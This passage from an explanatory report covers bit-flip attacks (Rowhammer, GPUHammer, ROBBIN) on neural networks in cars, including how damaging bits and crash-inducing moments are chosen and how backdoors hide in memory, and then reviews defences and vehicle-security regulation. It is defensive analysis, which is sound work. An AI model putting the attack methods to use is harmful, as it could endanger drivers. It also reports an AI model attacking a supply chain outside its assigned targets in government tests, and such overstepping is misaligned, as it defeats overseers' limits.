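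Flipping 13 of ResNet-18's 93 million bits reduced its accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 categories. The search for these bits needed a few hundred sample images but no correct labels, because it measured the loss against the intact model's own answers. The number of flips needed depends partly on the sample. Five searches on one smaller 8-bit network needed between 8 and 31 flips.

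### Rowhammer

The 2019 search assumes that the attacker can flip any bit it selects. Rowhammer is the usual way to attempt this with software alone. Working memory (DRAM) stores each bit as an electrical charge in a cell, and the cells sit in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. Reading a row slightly disturbs the neighbouring rows and makes their charge leak faster. If a program reads the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a bit in a neighbouring row may flip.

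Operating systems normally stop one program from writing to another's memory. Rowhammer gets around this because the attacker's program only reads its own rows, but repeated reads can flip bits in a neighbouring row, which may belong to someone else. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the first flips took 139,000 accesses to a row in DDR3 memory, 10,000 in the newer DDR4 and 4,800 in LPDDR4, a low-power type.

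### The wanted bits and the flippable ones

Hammering flips only some memory cells. Small manufacturing differences determine which ones, so two memory modules of the same model can have entirely different weak cells. A weak cell usually flips in only one direction, such as from 0 to 1. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 40 DDR4 modules in which hammering flipped between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits, with a median of 33.

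An attacker can look for a better match by moving the data. Computers divide memory into 4-kilobyte pages, and the operating system can put a page of weights in any free one. One gigabyte contains about 262,000 pages. If weak cells are spread evenly, about nine of those pages on the median module will have a bit that flips at any one chosen position. On the least vulnerable module, the chance of finding even one such page is about 3%. To flip two bits in the same page of weights, the attacker needs a memory page with bits that flip at both positions. Even on the median module, the chance of finding one in a gigabyte is about 1 in 3,500.

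Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020), in *DeepHammer*, therefore reversed part of the process by first testing the memory to find its weak cells and then searching the model for damaging bits that those cells could flip. Finally, they got the operating system to place the pages of weights containing those bits over the matching cells.

In an attack on real computers, researchers targeted 12 neural network designs for recognising images and speech. Flipping between 2 and 24 bits in memory was enough to reduce each network to random guessing, and the attack took minutes. Additional, unplanned flips surprisingly made the damage smaller, so the attacker had to choose the bits precisely.

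### Backdoors that disappear on reloading

A model that guesses at random is easy to notice, so an attacker may prefer a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears in the input. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier attacks that inserted backdoors through memory faults, and explains why a result on one memory module may not carry over to another.

OneFlip, one of the earlier attacks, needs to flip only one bit. But hammering a row also flips its other weak cells, which the backdoor's design doesn't account for. Roy and colleagues repeated the attack on three DDR4 modules, in which 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of the pages were vulnerable. Against ResNet-20, a small image classifier, the attack worked well on the first module. On the third, it succeeded on only 66.7% of images with the trigger, and accuracy on normal images fell from 90% to 64.2%, which an owner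 would probably notice.

ROBBIN accounts for every bit flip that a memory page will produce. For each promising page of weights, it tries several memory pages, applies all their known flips to a copy of the model, and keeps the one that strengthens the backdoor most without reducing normal accuracy too much. On all three modules and two network designs, about 90% of images containing the trigger produced the attacker's answer, while accuracy on normal images stayed above 83%.

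Part of the 90% success rate came from the trigger itself, a specially computed patch that covered about a tenth of each image. Without any bit flips, the patch fooled ResNet-20 49% or 62% of the time, depending on the number format. The researchers added the patch digitally at a fixed position, which is much easier than getting a sticker to appear in the right place in a moving car's camera image.

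Roy and colleagues point out that the backdoor exists only in working memory. An investigator who restarts the computer and then examines the model will find it clean. After a crash, a carmaker would need to save the memory's contents before switching the computer off, and few incident procedures are likely to include that step.

### Flips in graphics memory (2025)

Models often run on GPUs, which have their own type of memory. GPU memory responds more slowly and refreshes more often than ordinary memory, which leaves an attacker less time. Lin and colleagues made up for this by reading rows from many parallel threads and achieved the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU.

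The researchers tested three Nvidia products. They found eight weak bits in the four sections of memory they tested on an RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of memory, and none on an A100 or an RTX 3080. This doesn't prove that those two cards are safe, because a different chip or a more elaborate attack might give another result.

Eight weak bits in four sections of memory is very few, but the target models used 16-bit floating-point weights, and flipping the top exponent bit of such a weight can change its value enormously. The researchers moved each model around in memory so that a weak bit fell on a different weight each time, and reported the worst result of 50 attempts. When the weak bit was a weight's top exponent bit, one flip reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 80.26% to below 0.1%. Four other image classifiers did about as badly, and eight attempts were generally enough.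 Two other weak bits fell in the fraction part of the weights and had almost no effect.

The researchers had switched off error-correcting memory, which would have corrected all eight flips. It is optional on this card and off by default. Nvidia confirmed the problem after the team reported it in January 2025.

### Flips in a driver-assistance model (2026)

*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined how corrupting a model affects a car's driving, which a classifier's errors alone do not show. It tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai that drivers install in ordinary cars. Openpilot's main model, Supercombo, takes camera, radar and GPS data and predicts the lane, the vehicle ahead and the path the car should follow. The researchers ran the software in the CARLA simulator rather than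 in a real vehicle. They changed two bits of the model in each test, without using Rowhammer.

Supercombo has more than 53 billion possible pairs of bits, so they narrowed the search in two stages. First they scored each weight using recorded drives:

**importance = (gradient × weight)²**

They kept the 100 highest-scoring weights. Then they flipped candidate bits in those weights one at a time and measured how far the predicted path moved. They looked for the largest forward shift to cause acceleration and the largest sideways shift to cause steering. They kept the best bit and repeated the search for the second. Nearly all the chosen bits were sign or exponent bits.

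They chose the moment with simple rules about when each error is most dangerous. Unwanted acceleration matters most when the car is closing on the vehicle ahead and the headway is short:

**headway = distance to the vehicle ahead ÷ own speed**

The paper gives a headway of 2.5 seconds as an example threshold. Each simulation began at 35 miles per hour with a gap of 50 metres, a headway of about 3.2 seconds. At that speed, the rule would take effect once the gap fell below about 39 metres. The rules for steering errors took effect only when the car was moving fast enough and was close to the edge of its lane.

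The scenarios were a curve, a vehicle ahead that slowed, one that stopped and one that cut in. With five types of error and 20 repeats of each, this made 400 runs for the full method:

| Bits flipped | Moment | Followed too closely | Left the lane | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random, in the 20 most important weights | Random | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
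| Chosen by the search | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Chosen by the search | Chosen by the rules | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

When the attacker chose both which bits to flip and when to flip them, 85.5% of runs ended in a collision. Choosing the moment added only five percentage points, because a flipped bit stays flipped and a dangerous situation soon arises. It also made the danger develop sooner, after an average of 3.6 seconds instead of 6.5. Danger developed fastest, after 1.3 seconds, when the errors steered the car to the right.

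In the tests by Wong and colleagues, other parts of the software overrode a camera model's incorrect steering output. In this case, the model's errors reached the controls, probably because openpilot follows the model's predicted path more directly.

The result is strong evidence that flipping two bits can be enough, but the comparison with random flips overstates the value of the search. The simpler methods flipped only sign bits, which turns a weight of 0.02 into −0.02. The search could also flip exponent bits, which does far more damage in any weight. The paper's headline figure of 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best alternative also appears to come from adding the two hazard rates, (42.25 + 76) ÷ (3 + 1), which counts a run with both hazards twice.

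Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the test on a newer version of openpilot with a redesigned model and 16-bit weights. In two scenarios, with errors meant to cause acceleration, the car followed too closely in 35% of runs, left its lane in 50% and hit the vehicle ahead in 27.5%. The redesigned model was still vulnerable, though the collision rate was lower. Drivers are supposed to supervise openpilot, but the reported results do not include anyone braking or taking the wheel. An attentive driver might prevent many of the forward collisions but would have very little time to correct the steering.

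### An attack without the parameters (2026)

The searches described so far require the attacker to know the model's weights. Abumandour and colleagues removed that requirement by attacking the few small sets of numbers that an 8-bit model usually keeps in a more precise format. In image networks these are the biases, which the model adds to its sums after multiplying inputs by weights and often stores as 32-bit whole numbers.

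If a bias is 1,000, flipping its bit 20 adds or subtracts 2^20, or about a million. The change would be the same size if the bias were 50 or −3,000, so the attacker does not need to know the value. The model adds the bias at every position in the image, so the error spreads through one whole channel of the network. Because so many of the 32 bits are harmful to flip, the attacker can also accept whichever one happens to flip.

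This largely removes the problem of finding weak cells that match the bits an attacker wants to flip. The researchers calculate that, with only 0.01 weak bits per million and one gigabyte to search, an attacker has a 0.26% chance of flipping one particular bit, but at least a 94.8% chance of flipping some bit in the biases. In simulations of such memory, their attack reduced models to guessing in up to 84% of runs, while DeepHammer and two other attacks never did.

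They then ran the attack on a desktop computer whose memory had built-in Rowhammer protection. In the median attack, the accuracy of four language models fell to the level of guessing. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 96.1% to 21.6% on a task with ten categories, and four smaller networks ended at or near guessing. The attacker still has to know the model's architecture, meaning its layers and their sizes, and run a program on the same computer. But the attack still works after the owner retrains the weights, so a carmaker could not stop it with a software update that keeps the same architecture.

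Flipping bits in this way destroys the model's accuracy without making it produce a particular answer. A corrupted perception model would probably output nonsense in every frame, which is dangerous but easier to detect than a small, steady error in the predicted path.

### The access these attacks assume

| Work | Tested on | Knowledge of the model | Access to the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rakin and colleagues | Image classifiers | Weights and sample images | Some means of flipping chosen bits |
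| Yao and colleagues | Real computers | Weights | Ordinary program on the same machine, able to read the weight file |
| Lin and colleagues | Nvidia RTX A6000 | No particular weight needed | Ordinary program on the same GPU, error correction off |
| Roy and colleagues | Desktop with three memory modules | Weights | Ordinary program on the same machine, memory tested beforehand |
| Zhao and colleagues | Openpilot in a simulator | Weights | Assumed ability to flip two bits |
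| Abumandour and colleagues | Desktop | Architecture only | Ordinary program on the same machine |

None of these papers demonstrates a bit-flip attack on a production driving computer. Most concern rented servers on which strangers run programs side by side. Some mobility platforms may run their routing or dispatch models on such servers in a shared data centre. A driving computer normally runs only its maker's software, so an attacker would first need a flaw that lets her run her own program on it.

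If that flaw gave her full control, as in Tencent's study of a Tesla, she could often overwrite the weights directly and would not need Rowhammer. The technique is more useful to someone who has taken over a minor program on the same computer and cannot otherwise reach the model. Tesla's hardware 4 decrypts the weights only inside the accelerator, where an attack on ordinary DRAM would not reach the decrypted copy. Abumandour and colleagues note that researchers have caused faults in on-chip memory with lasers, but that requires physical access to the chip.

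### What the defences cost

Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025), in *ObfusBFA*, review published defences, and Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *BARE-AI*, propose a monitor built into the chip. Together with the attack papers, they give the following costs, measured on different systems:

| Defence | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory on the RTX A6000 | 6.5% of the memory, up to 12% of its bandwidth, AI tasks 3% to 10% slower |
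| Leaving vulnerable memory pages unused | 7% to 61% of the memory, depending on the module |
| Decoy weights with checksums (NeuroPots) | 9.7% more time, 1.4% lower accuracy |
| Smaller checker model (DeepDyve) | 9.1% more computation |
| Activation monitor (BARE-AI) | Under 3% more energy, under 4% more chip area, about 10% more delay |
| Running everything twice | Twice the computation |

A 10% delay may be tolerable in a car. If a model takes 50 milliseconds per frame, the monitor adds 5 milliseconds. A car at 100 km/h travels about 14 centimetres in that time. Doubling the computation is harder to accept in a vehicle with limited power and cooling.

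### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores a few extra bits with each small block of data. The usual type can correct one flipped bit in a block and detect two. Engineers chose this level of protection for accidents such as cosmic radiation, which seldom hits the same block twice. If a gigabyte is divided into blocks of 64 bits, two random flips have about a 1 in 134 million chance of landing in the same one. An attacker can deliberately target the same block repeatedly if it contains enough weak cells. With three or more flips, the memory may "correct" the data to another wrong value.

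Researchers disagree about how well error correction protects against this attack. Rahaman and colleagues describe it as ineffective against chosen flips, and object that correcting more errors requires more extra bits. Lin and colleagues conclude that it stops their attack with reasonable overhead. Their conclusion is convincing for the eight isolated flips they found, and an attacker who needs several flips in one block has far fewer places to choose from. But other researchers have produced Rowhammer flips in memory with error correction, so error correction makes the attack harder but does not rule it out.

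The driver-assistance study used pairs of bit flips because standard error correction cannot repair two in one code word. However, its published search does not appear to require both bits to be in the same code word, and the memory would correct each flip if they were in different ones. Even if both were in the same code word, the memory would report an error, and the outcome would depend on whether the car could respond safely.

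### Refresh-based protection

Most DDR4 memory includes target row refresh, which detects rows that a program reads unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. This adds little overhead and stops simple hammering. But the memory can track only a limited number of rows, so attackers read many rows at once to overload the tracker. Abumandour and colleagues succeeded on memory with this protection, and Lin and colleagues found signs of a similar mechanism in the A6000.

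A newer design counts the accesses to every row, so attackers have no tracker to overload. It is part of the DDR5 standard but needs new memory chips. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that used it. Cars stay on the road for many years, so older driving computers would lack it even if manufacturers adopted it quickly.

Software can instead store the model away from weak cells. Roy and colleagues tested this on their second module, where it restored ResNet-20's normal accuracy to 91% and reduced the backdoor's success rate to what the patch achieved alone. Avoiding every vulnerable page on that module would leave more than a third of the memory unused. A carmaker could keep that loss small by testing each module in the factory and rejecting the worst ones, but cells that passed the test might still be vulnerable to a better attack.

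### Checksums on weights

A computer can calculate a checksum of the weights when it loads them and repeat the calculation later to detect changes. The simplest checksum is the sum of all the weights. Flipping the top bit of +5 gives −123, which lowers the sum by 128. If the attacker also flips the top bit of a weight of −3, it becomes +125, which raises the sum by 128 and restores the original checksum. Two random flips in 8-bit weights would cancel out about one time in 16. An attacker who knows how the checksum is calculated can choose flips that always cancel out, if the memory allows those bits to be flipped.

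A cryptographic hash avoids this problem because nobody knows how to find a different set of weights with the same hash. Protection also depends on how much of the model the computer checks, and how often. To save time, some methods check only the layers or bits that earlier attacks usually targeted. RADAR, for example, concentrates on the top bits of 8-bit weights. Abumandour and colleagues, whose own attack targets the biases, point out that most such defences don't check them.

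Checking the whole model regularly may be practical. If a model occupies 500 megabytes and the computer can read and hash 50 gigabytes a second, a full check takes 10 milliseconds, so checking once a second would use 1% of that capacity. But in the driver-assistance study, errors to the right created a hazard after 1.3 seconds on average, so a check once a second would often detect them only just in time.

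Yan and colleagues instead try to make the attacker miss. Their method inserts random dummy operations that move the important bits to unpredictable places, and it assumes that a flip in the wrong place rarely matters. They tested this assumption on the code of a mathematical library that models use. Reversing 85 of 154,554 branch instructions reduced a model's accuracy, and reversing another 148 caused a crash or a long delay. Reversing the rest had no visible effect. The assumption is weaker for biases, where almost any flip in the right group of numbers may do harm.

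### Monitors and duplicate computation

A run-time monitor checks for the effects of a bit flip rather than the flip itself. BARE-AI measures the values passing through each layer, such as how many are zero and how widely they vary, and a small trained model classifies the pattern as normal or abnormal. Rahaman and colleagues report up to 98% detection on vision models and 74% to 95% on language models. The monitor's overhead stays the same however many bits the attacker flips. For a vehicle, the false alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate.

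Simpler monitors limit each value to the range seen in normal use, which works well against a weight that has jumped to 32,768. The limits made no difference to the success of the attack on biases, because 8-bit models already restrict their values to almost the same range. The flipped bias pushed a whole channel to the edge of that range and kept it there, so each value was within the limits even though the channel as a whole was wrong.

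Running a calculation twice catches accidental errors because a random fault is unlikely to affect both runs in the same way. But if both runs read the same corrupted weight, they will produce the same wrong answer. Each run needs its own copy of the weights in separate memory, and preferably on a separate chip, so that an attacker has to corrupt both copies.

DeepDyve reduces the computation needed to check for errors by comparing the main model's output with a smaller model's and running the main model again when they disagree. When Abumandour and colleagues attacked both models, DeepDyve flagged more than 96% of inputs, but running the main model again repeated the error because its weights were still corrupt.

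Loading a clean, signed copy of the weights would remove the bit flips. A moving car would need a second computer or a simple emergency controller to keep it in its lane during the reload. If the attacker's program is still running, it could start hammering again as soon as the new copy is in memory.

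## 2021 to the present: security rules and the defences they require

Every defence against these attacks takes money, memory or computing time, and for years carmakers decided for themselves which to use. Since 2021, regulators have narrowed that choice. In many countries a carmaker must now assess possible attacks, protect its cars against them and watch for new ones after the sale. But regulators wrote most of these rules with ordinary software in mind, and few mention trained models.

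### What European agencies advised in 2021

On 11 February 2021, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a report by Dede and colleagues on AI in self-driving cars. Dede and colleagues argued that carmakers needed more than ordinary software security, because engineers cannot check a trained model's rules line by line.

The report illustrated the problem using a model that recognises traffic signs. In one test, a disturbance added across an image made the model detect more than 100 signs where there were two. In another, a pattern resembling stickers made it classify a "keep right" sign as "priority road". Both tests were run on altered image files, not on real roads.

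Dede and colleagues made five main recommendations:

- Test models and their data for security throughout their life, because new data or an update can change how a model behaves.
- Extend security policies to suppliers.
- Design security into AI functions from the start, together with the security of the computers and networks around them.
- Prepare for incidents with response plans, procedures for distributing patches and simulated exercises.
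- Train developers in AI security, and have specialists in cars, machine learning and security work together.

The report acknowledged that the evidence at the time came from theory and controlled experiments. It had no legal force, but it suggested that carmakers could use a UN regulation that had entered into force three weeks earlier to help secure their supply chains. Many countries have since made supplier checks, monitoring and incident response legal duties, but systematic security testing of the models themselves is mostly still not required.

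### UN Regulation 155: cybersecurity

In countries that use type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. UN Regulation 155 (R155) adds cybersecurity to that approval. The Official Journal of the European Union's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) sets out two stages.

First, the authority examines the maker's cybersecurity management system, meaning its procedures for finding and handling risks. If they are adequate, the authority issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The procedures must cover development, production and the years after production ends, until no cars of that type remain in use.

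Second, the authority assesses the vehicle type. The maker must carry out an exhaustive risk assessment that covers suppliers and external systems, put proportionate protections in place and test them. The authority checks the documents and tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle, focusing on the risks the maker rated as high. It must refuse approval if the maker has not done the assessment or has not protected the vehicle against the identified risks.

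After approval, the maker still has to monitor cars on the road for attacks, deal with serious vulnerabilities "within a reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. If the reports or the response are inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate, and the vehicle approvals that depend on it may also be lost.

R155 also requires cars to provide data for investigating attacks but does not specify which data. A log of network messages would not reveal a backdoor that an attacker planted with bit flips.

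An annex lists threats that every maker must consider, including insiders who abuse their access to the maker's servers, accidental data sharing, forged CAN and V2X messages, stolen cryptographic keys and debugging ports left open after development. The list has no entry for adversarial examples, model extraction or poisoned training data. Makers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so they are not exempt from considering attacks on models, but they can decide how seriously to take them.

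The EU has applied R155 to new vehicle types since July 2022 and to existing types since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by the Vehicle Certification Agency, the British approval authority. The date for existing approvals of small-series cars was 7 July 2026. Britain's first mandatory date was 1 June 2026, for new types, according to the agency's *New GB Type Approval Legislation* (2025).

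The regulation changed little in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026), a record of UN negotiations, shows that the responsible working party approved a clarification of the regulation's scope in September. Governments are due to vote on it in March 2027. Germany has also raised the harder question of who keeps a car secure if its maker goes out of business (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). A company that no longer exists cannot issue patches, but the duty to keep its cars secure lasts as long as the cars do.

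### UN Regulation 156: software updates

Software updates can repair or compromise many cars at once, so UN Regulation 156 (R156) requires carmakers to protect the integrity and authenticity of updates. Intecs Solutions (2021), an Italian engineering firm, lists further conditions for over-the-air updates. The car must have enough power to finish the installation and be able to restore its functions if the update fails.

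*UN Regulation No 156* (2021), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, also requires makers to record an update's purpose, the systems it may affect and whether it changes anything that an authority approved. Makers must confirm that they have tested the update and can install it safely.

Retraining a model can change a car's behaviour without changing its ordinary code. Suppose a maker retrains its perception model to recognise delivery robots, and the car then brakes later for cyclists. Under R156, the maker has to work out whether its earlier test results still apply, but the regulation does not specify how to compare two versions of a neural network.

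The car or its maker's records must also identify the approved software version, so an inspector can compare it with the installed version. A version number helps reveal an unauthorised update, but it would not change if an attacker flipped bits in the model's working memory.

By April 2026, 61 countries and other parties had signed up to R156 (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 156*, 2026). In November 2025, governments adopted a revised version, the 01 series, by 42 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, 2026). In 2026, a UN group proposed new guidance on compliance (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, 2026). In the EU, R156 also began to apply on 7 July 2026 to new complete vehicles whose makers send updates that affect approved characteristics.

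### The standards behind the rules

R155 states what vehicle makers must achieve but leaves much of the method to them. Many follow ISO/SAE 21434, a voluntary standard that covers a vehicle's electronics from first concept to scrapping. The Vehicle Certification Agency says the standard's requirements map closely onto R155. The standard defines procedures and a common vocabulary for risk, but SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021) notes that it prescribes no particular technology. For example, a maker can comply without encrypting its model weights if its risk assessment supports that choice.

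The 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434 will probably remain current for several years. Krzeszewski (2025), in *ISO/SAE 21434 2nd edition*, expected work on a new edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The plans include more guidance and at least two worked examples of risk assessment, so that readers do not treat a single example as a template.

Companion documents are meant to fill some gaps sooner. One describes assurance levels, which let a maker apply stricter engineering to riskier parts, and another covers testing. HORIBA MIRA's *Update on ISO/SAE PAS 8475 and TR 8477* (2025) gave early 2026 as the expected publication date for both. A separate ISO draft, *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering*, covers how to audit management systems and what skills auditors need.

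ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals directly with AI in vehicles, but it covers safety rather than security. It helps engineers reduce dangerous errors caused by unsuitable training data, design mistakes or random hardware faults, such as a bit flipped by cosmic radiation. An attacker deliberately flipping a chosen bit is a security problem, so a maker that wants to protect a model from attack has to combine the two standards itself.

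### China's standard and the American restrictions

China's mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and will apply to existing types from 2028. Like R155, it requires a management system, but it also sets technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, updates and stored data. For instance, certain connected systems must not contain serious flaws that the maker has left unaddressed for more than six months after a recognised vulnerability database published them.

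Specific tests make it easier to compare cars and harder for a maker to explain away a weakness. They also become outdated sooner, and makers can design cars just to pass them. In May 2026, Chinese organisations proposed a UN rule on vehicle data security, with a basic framework and specific requirements by February 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

R155 does not apply in the United States because carmakers there certify their own vehicles instead of seeking type approval. In January 2025, however, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that restricts connected-car technology in passenger vehicles when China or Russia owns, controls or can direct the supplier.

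The rule bans the covered software starting with model year 2027, so it began to affect new cars in 2026. This software runs the vehicle's external radio links or drives the car without constant human supervision. The rule also bans hardware for the radio links starting with model year 2030. Makers may keep using software that a restricted supplier finished before 17 March 2026, as long as no restricted company maintains or changes it afterwards. The rule does not cover LiDAR units or cameras, although perception models depend on them.

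Supporters of a ban can point out that a government could order a supplier to hide a backdoor that ordinary testing might miss. A ban removes that supplier's access. But none of the demonstrated attacks on the Jeep, Tesla's computers or Subaru's website needed a hostile supplier, and a car made entirely by trusted companies can still have an unprotected gateway or a weak password reset.

### How the EU AI Act treats vehicles and traffic systems

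The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for AI systems it classes as high-risk. It treats a model in a car very differently from a model in a traffic control centre.

The Act's detailed requirements do not apply directly to cars, but the European Commission must take them into account when it writes future rules under type-approval law. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that this depends on which models count as "safety components". In European law on machinery and lifts, a safety component is an extra that the product can work without, such as an emergency stop. But almost every model that affects safety in a self-driving car is one the car needs in order to drive.

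The Act applies directly to road traffic and lists AI used as a safety component in managing and operating it as high-risk. A similar difficulty arises here, because the Act's introductory text describes such components as protecting people or infrastructure without being necessary for the system to function. A model that keeps a light red while someone is still crossing fits this description well. An operator might argue that a model that sets ordinary green times does not, since the signals could not operate without it. Yet falsified inputs to the green-time model could cause congestion across a city.

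Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. It names several attacks on models, including poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to them. These requirements are much closer to the 2021 advice than anything in R155, although what counts as "appropriate" is open to dispute.

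The direct duties for traffic systems were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports the new dates. Carmakers will not automatically have to comply with Article 15 on the second date, because that depends on rules still to come under type-approval law.

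Other governments are at an earlier stage. In Britain, the Department for Transport's *Transport Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) listed an analysis of the risks of AI in transport as work still to do.

### Rating two attacks

R155 and ISO/SAE 21434 depend on threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA), which carmakers use to rate possible attacks. An analyst identifies what an attacker could damage, estimates the harm and judges how feasible the attack is. The carmaker then decides whether to avoid the risk, reduce it, share it (for example through insurance) or accept it.

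ISO/SAE 21434 rates harm to safety, finances, operations and privacy separately, each from negligible to severe. One of its optional methods for judging the feasibility of an attack gives points for five kinds of difficulty. A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a company runs 10,000 robotaxis. In the first attack, an intruder breaks into the fleet server and orders every car to stop at once. In the second, someone gets at the driving computer of one parked car, uses a published voltage-glitching method to bypass secure boot, and installs altered driving software. An analyst might rate them as follows:

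| Factor | Fleet server breach | Points | Glitching one car | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to six months | 17 | Up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | Expert | 6 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge | Restricted documents | 3 | Public | 0 |
| Opportunity | Server always online | 0 | Hours alone with the car | 4 |
| Equipment | Ordinary computer | 0 | Specialised electronics | 4 |
| Total | Very low feasibility | 26 | Medium feasibility | 15 |
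| Safety impact on each car | Major: serious injury possible | | Severe: death possible | |

On these ratings, glitching looks like the greater risk. It is easier, and it could do more harm to the car concerned. But the safety rating describes how badly an attack could injure someone, without counting how many people it could injure. To include the size of the fleet, the analyst can estimate:

**expected injuries per year = chance of a successful attack × cars affected × chance of injury per car**

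| Attack | Chance of success per year | Cars affected | Chance of injury per car | Expected injuries per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet server breach | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.1 |
| Glitching one car | 1 in 20 | 1 | 1 in 2 | 0.025 |

The server breach is 50 times less likely, but its expected harm is four times as great. It would also cause about 100 injuries at once, which could overwhelm a city's ambulances.

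A cheap defence would be for the server to refuse to stop more than 50 cars without a second person's approval. This would reduce the expected number of injuries to 0.0005, as long as the intruder could not repeat the command. The company would need an exception for real emergencies, such as a faulty update that makes the whole fleet unsafe.

Nobody can measure a figure such as "1 in 1,000" in advance, and experts may disagree widely about it. An analyst who assumed that breaking into a fleet server takes six months would have been badly wrong about Subaru's staff website. The glitching example is also incomplete, because an attacker might want to extract the car's AI model rather than control the car. Other cars may run the same model, so that attack needs a separate rating that reflects the impact on the whole fleet.

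Ratings also change over time. Before anyone had published the glitching method, the attacker might have needed six months and restricted documents, for a total of 34 points. Publication reduced the total to 15, although the car had not changed. This is partly why R155 requires makers to keep their assessments current.

### Ratings that assume experts are scarce

AI systems could lower these totals by supplying expertise. If one helped a moderately skilled intruder break into the fleet server within a month, the total for that attack would fall from 26 to 10, and its feasibility would rise from very low to high. The total for glitching would fall only from 15 to 12, because the attacker would still need the equipment and hours alone with the car.

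Evaluations in 2026 make this a realistic concern. In September, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*). Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked a software supply chain outside its assigned targets, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

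These results concern general computer systems, and the public version of the model refuses advanced cyber requests. No published evaluation appears to have measured how much such a model helps someone attack a vehicle, a signal controller or a fleet server. Carmakers therefore cannot yet base new ratings on direct evidence, but they can check which of their "very low" ratings depend mainly on a shortage of experts, and should start with those for remote attacks.

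### Whether rules about process improve security

The first argument for regulating process concerns suppliers. Checkoway and colleagues found in 2011 that suppliers often withheld their source code from carmakers. Under R155, carmakers must show that they manage supplier risks, so they have a strong reason to demand information in their contracts.

A process can also cope with attacks that nobody had thought of when regulators wrote the rules. For example, a duty to monitor new research and update the assessment covers the 2026 attack on a model's biases, which a technical checklist from 2021 would not have mentioned. This works only if the maker takes the duty seriously.

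The penalty is also substantial, because a maker without approval cannot sell the car. Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 instead of redesigning its electronics to comply with R155. The decision shows that the regulation affects business decisions, but not that the cars still on sale are harder to attack.

Critics object that such rules certify paperwork. The Vehicle Certification Agency describes its assessments as audits, in which it examines a maker's management systems and interviews staff. An audit can show that a maker has a procedure for rating attacks without showing that the ratings are right. The maker's ratings also guide the authority's tests, so a risk the maker underestimates may be neither guarded against nor tested for.

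Listing a threat in R155 does not guarantee protection against it either. The regulation names accidental data sharing, but Volkswagen still exposed its customers' locations. It also names the extraction of cryptographic keys, yet researchers extracted keys from Tesla's hardware 4. However, R155 requires proportionate rather than perfect protection, and Tesla may have judged that an attack requiring physical access was an acceptable risk.

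Germany reported a further weakness after a case in which one country's authority certified a maker's management system and another country's approved the vehicle, so neither had assessed everything. In May 2026, Germany, France, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the UK proposed that the same authority should do both, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155 and R156* (2026). Industry associations responded in June with an alternative that would keep separate authorities but let the one approving the vehicle request more information (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). By July the UN group had discussed the German proposal and planned a separate meeting on it.

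No public study appears to have compared attacks on similar cars with and without R155 approval, so neither supporters nor critics of the regulation can prove their case. The argument that required processes improve security is convincing for supplier control and monitoring, which many makers had neglected. The objection that they produce paperwork instead is stronger for trained models, because the rules neither list the main attacks on these models nor require a standard test. Authorities could reduce this problem without a new regulation by testing some risks that the maker rated as low, since R155 tests should focus on high-rated risks but need not be limited to them.

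### Defences and remaining gaps

A maker or city that wants to go beyond the minimum can compare the evidence for each defence:

| Attack route | Usual defences | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged messages inside a car | Gateways, message authentication, intrusion detection | Researchers reprogrammed gateways in a Jeep and a Tesla that did not verify new software | A compromised driving computer can send commands with valid tags |
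| Tampering with traffic signals | New passwords, encrypted links, conflict monitors | The monitors in Michigan blocked conflicting green lights regardless of network commands | Monitors cannot recognise harmful timings that use permitted lights |
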